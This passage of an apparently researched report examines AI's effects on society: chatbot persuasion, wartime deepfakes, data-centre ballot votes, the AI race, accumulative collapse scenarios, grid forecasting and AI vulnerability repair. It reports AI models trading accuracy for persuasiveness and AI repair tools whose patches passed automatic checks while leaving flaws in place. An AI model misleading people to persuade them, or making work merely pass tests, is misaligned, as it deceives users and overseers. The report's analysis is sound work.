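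Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8.3 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI, added only about 0.4 points. Extra training made a small, freely available model as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a model that persuasive.

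The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims and judged 81% of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The number of claims seemed to matter more for persuasion than lying did, and models that made more claims tended to make more mistakes. A model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

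A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 leading competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. It lost this advantage when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Participants were almost unable to tell whether a partner's claims were accurate.

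These results concern opinions, but the outcome of an emergency depends on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A chatbot that is good at changing minds about taxes may therefore be no better than others at persuading people to ignore an evacuation order.

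The effects fade quickly. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiments also paid people to take part in long conversations that most would not seek out. If a campaign persuaded 2% of a country's adults to have one, average opinion would shift by about 0.26 points at first, falling to 0.04 points some months later. That would change the result only in a very close vote. The effect could be larger if people talk to chatbots about politics repeatedly, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week.

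### Forged and recycled footage in two wars

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched strikes on Pakistan on 7 May. The two nuclear-armed states attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) examined 437 false or misleading posts on X about the fighting between India and Pakistan. Of these, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write. An AI-made image of a ruined stadium in the Pakistani city of Rawalpindi drew 9.6 million views. Indian television channels reported a coup in Pakistan and the capture of Islamabad, neither of which happened. An Indian government minister shared a false report that India's navy had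 attacked Karachi, illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill.

Most of this material did not need AI. Khan and colleagues found that both sides relied mainly on old or unrelated pictures, some from the war in Gaza. *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025), by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, reports a similar result. BOOM published 101 fact-checks that May, 69 of them about the conflict. About 64% of the 101 dealt with old or unrelated content, and 13 involved AI.

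Hoax messages during the war warned that Pakistani ransomware would shut down India's cash machines. Several news outlets repeated the warning, although the same story had circulated since 2017. The State Bank of India denied it. BOOM does not mention a rush to withdraw cash.

AI played a larger part in the Iran war. By 1 April 2026, about a month after the first strikes, the news agency AFP had published more than 500 fact-checks of false claims about the war, and between a fifth and a quarter of the claims used AI, according to Chopra's *What's real anymore?* (2026). AFP and BOOM choose what to check differently, so the increase from 13% is only a rough comparison. A fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views before a Community Note appeared under it.

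Some people also rejected genuine footage. In one video, the light made the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appear to have a sixth finger, and a post suggesting that the video was AI-made drew nearly five million views. Netanyahu then filmed himself in a coffee shop, holding up both hands, and a detection tool wrongly rated that video as 96.9% AI-generated.

The school strike in Minab shows how fakes can hurt the people they are supposed to support. An official Iranian account posted a picture of a bloodstained child's backpack that AFP judged very likely to be AI-made. *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that opposition media and Iranians abroad dismissed authentic images of the victims as fakes. Such doubt helps anyone with something to hide, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*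 (Cai, 2026) reports that President Trump said Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters had verified footage of explosive-laden boats apparently attacking two tankers.

Fakes can reduce trust in this way even if nobody believes them. If 1 war clip in 20 is fake, a viewer who cannot tell them apart and trusts every clip is right 95% of the time. If the number of fakes grows tenfold and the number of genuine clips stays the same, that falls to about 66%. It is then reasonable to doubt each clip, but viewers will doubt genuine evidence of a bombed school just as much.

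### Whether the fakes changed any decision

View counts measure how widely a fake spread, not how many people believed it, though some clearly did. South Asian Voices (2025) describes a student in New Delhi who panicked at televised reports of a Pakistani strike on her hometown, and fear in Karachi and Peshawar after footage of the supposed naval attack. These accounts don't establish how many people were frightened or what they did next.

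Claims about how false content affected governments go further than the evidence. Khan and colleagues write that it contributed to the escalation in May 2025, but they do not measure its effect. According to The Tribune (2026), SIPRI argued that the crisis, which involved AI-made falsehoods, could have "easily spiralled" into a longer conflict with a risk of nuclear war. The fighting ended after four days, which counts against the idea that the fakes made either government lose control of the escalation, though it does not show that they were harmless.

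Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) reports the best-documented case of a leader reacting to a fake. Trump saw footage of the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire and asked a general, who said that nothing had hit it. The general served as a second, independent warning system, which can expose a false alarm.

Not every leader can make that call. Trump also shared an AI-made video of an American attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026). Iranian leaders could check it only if they could contact the island, and American strikes had already damaged Iran's command system. A fake is more dangerous to a government whose communications have failed, because that government has fewer ways to disprove it.

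### Following instructions in an emergency

Fakes can weaken an emergency response only if people see them, lose trust in a genuine warning as a result, and then act differently. The wartime evidence is mostly about whether people saw the fakes.

Many people fail to act on warnings even when no fakes are circulating. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a simulation in which participants received a conventional text alert about a local flood risk. Only 42% took the recommended action within 20 minutes. Most of the others ignored the alert, did not see how it concerned them, or waited for confirmation.

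The added effect of false messages would be hard to detect. In a hypothetical case where they reached a fifth of these people and made those recipients a quarter less likely to act, the share who acted would fall from 42% to about 40%. Researchers would need about 8,600 people in each of two groups to detect that fall reliably, so a study of one flooded town could easily miss it. Clearer alerts that persuaded half of those who did nothing to act would raise the share from 42% to 71%.

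Laboratory games come closer to testing the effect directly. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) uses data from an online game with real money, in which players linked in networks of 20 exchanged messages about a possible disaster. They could pay a dollar to evacuate, and those who stayed lost their money if the disaster struck. Such games let researchers follow a rumour from person to person, but the players risk far less than people deciding whether to leave their homes in a real disaster.

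The rumours that followed the Iberian blackout led to little unrest, which is somewhat reassuring. Losing the internet probably limited those rumours, but it also cut people off from official corrections, so it is useful to keep a battery radio for receiving them.

A long crisis in which phones still work would be a harder test of public trust. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* that rumours spread fastest when reliable information is scarce and feelings run high. Officials can make reliable information less scarce by quickly publishing what they know. But if ministers and presidents share fakes themselves, people have good reason to doubt their next genuine warning.

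### The votes of 3 November 2026

Public consent is easier to measure, because voters have been asked directly. On 3 November 2026, people in 10 American states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. About half the restrictions were in Ohio.

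National Law Review shows that many of the successful measures were narrow, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes them all as bans or halts on construction. Some applied only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Others were severe. One Kansas measure imposes a 10-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

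Voters' main concerns were electricity bills, water, pollution, noise and the loss of farmland. Many also wanted a say in what companies build near them, and citizens' petitions had put more than half of the measures on the ballot. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their own communities, with little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Opposition to AI itself may have added to the vote against data centres, but concerns about bills and water would apply to any large industrial user.

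### Effects on energy plans and AI strategy

Estimates of how much local opposition slows data center construction differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open by 2027. According to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion between March and June 2025. The Data Center Watch figure counts opposition of every kind, including protests that only postponed a project, and construction was growing fast at the time.

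The November votes will probably affect future sites more than current ones, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. Owners of existing data centres may gain, since less competition will let them charge higher rents.

Fewer new data centres would put less strain on the grid, and much of Ohio lies in PJM's region, which is already short of capacity. But if companies responded to a 25-megawatt limit by building many small sites, more of their load could fall outside NERC's proposed reliability rules, which would start at 50 megawatts. A voltage dip could still disconnect those sites together if they used similar backup settings. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts as their largest projects face delays.

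The votes are also a setback for President Trump, who wants the United States to be the world's "AI capital" and has said that communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor". MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warned before the election that such limits could substantially reduce AI capacity. Companies may respond by moving to more welcoming towns, which would delay them but leave national capacity much the same. If they moved abroad instead, for example to the Gulf, American voters' worries about their bills would have led to more computing being built within range of Iranian drones.

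Opposition has also changed the terms that technology companies offer. Trump has pressed them to promise to cover the costs they impose on the grid and to pay local communities an energy dividend. These promises came too late to win over most voters in November, but they suggest that public consent depends partly on the financial terms.

### Whether the votes are a security problem

One view is that none of this needs a security response. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, reads the Ohio results as a demand for local control and strict oversight. Deciding whether a factory, a quarry or a data centre suits a town is ordinary local politics, and the decisions can be corrected. Many of the limits expire, and elected officials can reject restrictions. Maine's governor, for example, vetoed a bill passed by the legislature that would have paused data centre construction until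 November 2027 (MultiState, 2026).

The main objection is that each town considers the harm to itself, while most of the benefits of AI go to people elsewhere. Hundreds of sensible local refusals could add up to a national shortage of computing. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a rival state could also encourage such refusals with an information campaign. Neither point makes the voters a threat, since they had their own reasons and the effect of their decisions so far looks small compared with what companies are building.

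Treating opponents as a security problem could also damage trust. People who hear officials describe a complaint about electricity bills as help for China may be slower to believe those officials during a blackout. If a national shortage did develop, Congress could address it through ordinary legislation. It already lets federal regulators approve interstate gas pipelines over local objections, and it could publicly debate similar powers for data centres.

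## Feedback loops: the AI race and the slow loss of resilience

National leaders care how a town votes on a data centre partly because they think their country is in a race. Each side spends more because the other does, so this feedback loop can turn alarm in one government into extra load on a power grid. Some scholars also fear a slower loop, in which repeated small harms leave a society less able to recover from the next one. Company accounts and export rules provide some evidence about the race, but the slow loss of resilience is still mostly a hypothesis.

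### The race loop in 2026

The loop starts when companies and governments buy chips and electricity in the hope of gaining a military and economic advantage. This alarms their rivals, who then spend more themselves.

In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic sells such models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the Pentagon's growing dependence on Maven suggests that American commanders share it.

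Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future leases, buildings, equipment and energy, by Bloomberg's count (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and some of the rest is unrelated to data centres. Morgan Stanley also estimated roughly $3 trillion, but for a different group of seven companies and counting only commitments not yet on their balance sheets (Axios, *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, 2026). Annual spending is smaller, and Singh's *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms* puts the likely 2026 total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $760 billion, around 85% more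 than in 2025.

Fear of China probably explains only part of this. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) described a "game of leapfrog" between three or four big American companies, which would continue even if China had no AI industry. The companies' race and the rivalry between governments are separate feedback loops that draw on the same chips and power stations.

Government alarm shows up more clearly in export policy. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, issued a rule to stop restrictions on physical shipments from being "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world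 that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a large site such as Project Rainier holds.

The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts using them to serve a restricted customer, its owner needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators who already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also extends licensing to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think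 chips may reach China through these countries.

### What the chip rule does to Chinese laboratories

Moonshot, a Beijing company, is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said Moonshot would expect the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

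The rule caused only part of this delay. Zhipu was already behind, partly because American companies have become better at blocking *distillation*, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns, though Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from its own design. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution separates the two effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), where SI is the US government's new name for AI. He says blocking distillation slows the refinement of existing models in the near term, while limits on computing power threaten *pretraining*, the long and expensive stage that gives a new model its basic abilities.

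Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models, three to six months behind the best American ones in September, could fall nine months behind. China's reaction matters more for the loop. Moonshot is trying to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. These companies are seeking new suppliers, but the rule is too new to show whether it has made China spend more in total. The last step of the loop, from alarm to higher spending, therefore has the least evidence.

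### Richardson's arms-race equations

Between the two world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, wrote down equations for this kind of loop. Let x and y be the stocks of arms, or here of computing power, that two rivals have built up. Each stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure each side's *reaction*, or how strongly it responds to what the other has. The numbers a and b measure *restraint*, or how much cost and weariness slow further building. The constants g and h represent motives to build that would exist without any rival, such as ambition, a grievance or, for AI, the hope of profit.

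If y rises by one unit, x eventually settles k/a units higher, and each unit of that increase raises y by l/b units. A full trip round the loop multiplies the original change by kl/(ab). The race settles down if this factor is less than 1, which happens when the product of the restraints, ab, exceeds the product of the reactions, kl.

Suppose both sides have a restraint of 0.6, a reaction of 0.5 and the same push g. The product of the restraints (0.36) is greater than the product of the reactions (0.25), so the race is stable. Both stocks level off when 0.5x − 0.6x + g = 0, which gives x = 10g. If each side ignored its rival, the equation would be −0.6x + g = 0, and each stock would level off at about 1.67g. Reacting to each other leaves both sides with six times as much, and neither is ahead.

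The table shows each side's stock if both start at zero and the rates are yearly. In the last row, the reaction is higher, at 0.65, which makes the race unstable.

| Reaction | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores rival) | 1.16g | 1.66g | 1.67g | 1.67g |
| 0.5 | 1.81g | 6.32g | 8.65g | 10g |
| 0.65 | 2.10g | 12.97g | 34.37g | None |

The stable and unstable races look much the same after two years, so no one can tell from the jump in Alphabet's commitments whether the AI race will keep escalating or level off.

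One side can calm the race alone, but it ends up behind, which is what governments fear. If only one rival halves its reaction, from 0.5 to 0.25, it settles at 3.6g and the other at 4.7g, both far below 10g.

Export controls change the other side's numbers. Suppose the chip rule raises China's restraint from 0.6 to 0.8 by making computing power more expensive. The United States then settles at 5.7g and China at 4.8g. But if the rule also doubles China's constant push, because Beijing decides it must have its own chip industry, the figures go back up to 7.8g and 7.4g. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

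Richardson's equations fitted the growth of European arms budgets before 1914 well, but the fit rests on only a handful of yearly totals. They also omit important features of AI competition. The equations assume two rivals that respond automatically to the size of each other's stock, without looking ahead, bargaining or sabotaging each other's projects. There are more than two AI companies, and they care mostly about who currently has the best model. Computing power, unlike a battleship, earns money, so a profitable company may have little reason to hold back. Better algorithms also let a country do more with the same chips. The equations are useful for showing which quantities matter, but not for predicting how much anyone will spend.

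### What could slow the race

Electricity limits the United States more than China. Kalra and colleagues report that from 2010, China added an average of about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and the United States about 1. PJM's grid is already short of capacity, and some American towns are voting against new sites. China's main shortage is in chips. The American government can make that shortage worse, and it is working hard to ease its own electricity constraints.

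Cost is a stronger restraint in principle. AI spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more than their businesses bring in. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Fortune, summed up shareholders' complaint as "you're investing all our money". AI hardware also lasts only about five years, according to Singh. If a company must replace a fifth of its equipment every year to maintain its capacity, wear alone gives it a restraint of about 0.2 in Richardson's terms. Long leases weaken the restraint from cost, because a company that has signed for 30 years can't easily cut back when returns disappoint.

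Some AI companies say they are also holding back by choice. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were better protection against theft of the model and better alignment (making sure the model does what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

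Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it will matter much less than that. Their model's median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). That is about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. If it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, the forecasters expect full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company, which Amodei wants Congress to impose, would delay it by about two months. All these figures come from one group's model and have wide margins of error.

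A voluntary delay can reassure a rival only if the rival believes it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Beijing would still have to trust Anthropic about its length. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic hopes others will copy its safety practices but also gives them a reason to race by building ever stronger models.

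On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit that companies can evade undetected gives their rivals little reassurance. Neither company's plan binds China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably need an international agreement.

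### Many small harms

A race also leaves less time to repair the damage AI causes, which matters if that damage builds up, as Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

An *existential* catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writers imagine it as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine escaping control. Kasirzadeh proposes an *accumulative* route. Smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The model is climate change, where no single car trip or power station does much harm but together they change the climate.

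In this argument, AI first causes a local disturbance, which spreads through links between the economy, politics and the armed forces. Disturbances then amplify one another until, at some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In one of the loops Kasirzadeh describes, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions a little each time.

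The "perfect storm MISTER" thought experiment combines these harms in an imagined 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, forged media have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology, a more extreme version of the division that chip controls encourage.

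Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public unwilling to cooperate, and AI errors that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The trigger is the weakest point of the story. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the story's simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a strong one. The attack is far larger than any on record and probably larger than the $100 billion blackout that GovAI studied. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing how a weakened society and a healthy one cope with the same ordinary shock.

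### Do the harms add up?

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast societies repair the damage. Kasirzadeh allows for "local recoveries" but draws them as dips in a line that keeps rising. That continued rise is an assumption, and a simple invented model shows how much the outcome depends on it.

Suppose the damage to a society is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is collapse. New harms add 5 points a year, and people repair a quarter of the existing damage each year. Damage then settles at 20, where repairs equal new harms. At 6 points a year it settles at 24. After any shock short of collapse, damage returns to the same level, so the accumulation hypothesis is false in this version.

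Now suppose damage also slows repair, because a divided public agrees on less or a poorer government has fewer engineers. If the repair rate falls from a quarter towards zero in proportion to the damage, society repairs 0.25D(1 − D/100) points a year, where D is the damage. This is at most 6.25 points.

| New harm per year | Damage settles at | Extra shock that causes collapse | Years to repair half of a small shock |
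|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 82 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28 | 45 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 13.9 |
| 7 | Nowhere | None needed | – |

Raising the yearly harm from 5 to 6 points cuts the size of the shock needed for collapse by more than half, and at 7 points society collapses without any shock. Kasirzadeh describes this. So the dispute is about whether damage from AI makes societies slower to repair the next harm.

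The evidence is mixed. Grid operators agreed new guidelines that dealt with wind and solar farms disconnecting during minor faults. Chatbots' persuasive effects mostly fade within months, and Spain and Portugal restored their grids within 15 hours of a blackout. But Virginia's data centres dropped off the grid three times in about two years, and the last loss was the largest. Recorded cyber extortion also keeps rising. People adapt, but sometimes more slowly than the problem grows. None of these cases shows one harm slowing the repair of a different one, which is the mechanism the hypothesis depends on.

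Many civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects, which is also evidence against a collapse with no recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out that COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted the whole world economy. This is good evidence that harm travels quickly. But the world economy was growing again by 2021, helped by vaccines distributed through the same global connections, so the pandemic is also evidence that an interconnected world can recover.

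Researchers in a different tradition doubt that collapse requires slow erosion. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures interact in unforeseen ways and bring down a complex, tightly connected system even though each part appears to work as intended. On this view, a healthy society with a low damage score could still collapse suddenly.

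Critics also object that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to yield predictions. Kasirzadeh answers that its complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulations, but concedes that nobody yet knows which signs would warn of an approaching threshold. The last column of the table suggests one possible sign. If damage slows repair, a society approaching the threshold should take increasingly long to recover from shocks of the same size. Researchers could look for this by measuring how long utilities take to restore power after similar storms, or how long public trust takes to return after similar scandals.

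## Benefits that carry from one sector to another

If damage in one sector can slow repairs in another, an improvement can also speed them up. A utility that restores power soon after a storm brings phone masts back before their batteries run out, and ambulance crews need the phones. This is a spillover benefit. Three questions help to separate the solid claims about AI's benefits of this kind from the hopeful ones:

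1. Has anyone measured the gain?
2. Does it reach another sector?
3. Does it survive the new dependency it creates? Anyone who relies on an AI tool can lose it, or can go on using it after an attacker has corrupted it.

### Running a power grid

Grid operators keep spare power stations ready in case demand exceeds their forecast. AI can improve these forecasts by learning how demand varies with weather, holidays and economic activity. It can also spot unusual readings that point to a fault, and help choose which power stations to run (*dispatch*). AI can also estimate how much power a line can carry in the day's weather, where operators have traditionally relied on a cautious fixed limit. Full lines force operators to run expensive power stations, which costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, according to CSIS.

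Grid operators have been slow to use AI in their daily work. In International Energy Agency surveys that CSIS cites, 70% of operators used AI for planning and managing equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting.

The evidence that AI makes electricity supply more secure is mixed. *The use of AI for improving energy security*, a RAND study by van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), reviewed AI applications in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom and tested some of them in a computer model of a power system. Tools on the customer's side of the meter helped, especially software that moves demand to off-peak hours. The researchers found no evidence that tools on the grid's side were effective, though they say their method may explain this. Combining several tools did not improve security in every respect.

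Forecasting, fault detection and dispatch are mostly grid-side tools, so the study offers little support for the uses that operators hear most about. But CSIS cites a review with dozens of cases in which AI improved on existing practice. Both findings can be right, because a tool can do its own task better than the old method without reducing blackouts.

*Identifying high-impact consumers' behavioural changes for flexibility and demand reduction* (2025), a European modelling study that was not about AI, supports the customer-side result. It compared ways of changing energy use in a net-zero system and found that flexible demand was among the most valuable. Data centres could contribute by cutting their demand on request.

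A more reliable grid helps every sector that uses electricity, so these gains would spread widely. Whether they survive the new dependency depends on how operators use them. Suppose a forecast is typically wrong by 2 gigawatts, meaning that its errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. An operator with 6.2 gigawatts in reserve then runs short about once in 1,000 hours, or every six weeks. If AI cuts the typical error to 1.5 gigawatts, the operator has two options:

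- It can keep the full reserve. Shortages then fall to about once in six years, though real forecasts make large errors more often than a bell curve implies.
- It can cut the reserve to 4.6 gigawatts and save money. Shortages still come every six weeks. If the AI tool fails and the operator has to go back to the old forecast, they come about every four days.

If a grid operator uses the whole gain from a new forecast to save money, the grid becomes more fragile on bad days without becoming any safer on normal ones. This is also a reason to keep the old forecast running alongside the new one.

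Customer-side tools carry a different danger. A company that manages a million electric cars, each charging at 7 kilowatts, controls 7 gigawatts of demand, nearly twice what left PJM's grid in July 2026. One faulty update or one intruder could switch it all off at once. Limiting how much load a single command can move would reduce this danger. Van Soest and colleagues also list dependence on one supplier, unexplained actions by the software, and failures in how people and machines work together as risks. They note that few policies deal specifically with AI in energy.

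### A contest to repair software

AI's benefits are better measured in software repair. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and fix flaws, without human help, in *open-source* software (code that anyone may use). Much of this code runs in infrastructure and medical systems. Seven of the 42 teams reached the August 2025 final, which lasted about 143 hours.

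The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real programs. Together, the AI systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost was about $152 per task.

A patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same planted flaws to two simpler AI repair tools and had two reviewers read each patch that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the program from crashing but left the flaw in place, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges. The two tools cost about $341 to run, and the reviewing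 took two weeks of a person's work. Among the challenge's finalists, patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

The contest also tested reliability. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. A hospital that depended on such a system would care more about its reliability than its best score.

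After the contest, DARPA paid the teams to work on software in everyday use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One team has worked with the US health department to fix many flaws in medical devices. Infrastructure operators have been harder to recruit, and the third-placed team had signed agreements with "fewer than five". Some operators did not understand the tools, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Operators can still benefit indirectly, because equipment makers build open-source code into their products.

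### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

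Repair went more slowly in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By late May, their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company expected more patches to follow, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's records about five months into Project Glasswing. Of the company's 26,153 findings, its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, which is under 2% in either case. Maintainers rated about 51% of the flaws as high or critical, whereas Claude had rated about 92% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s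 Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its totals without releasing the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

AI has therefore produced a large, measured gain in finding software flaws and a much smaller one in fixing them. Owners of private code fix flaws faster. Companies used another Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they were repairing their own software.

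### Who gets the protection

A patch protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* summarises the 2026 edition of a yearly data-breach study by Verizon, the American telephone company. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43. These figures predate the surge in AI-found flaws. Microsoft's update for November 2026 alone fixed 1,252 flaws, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026).

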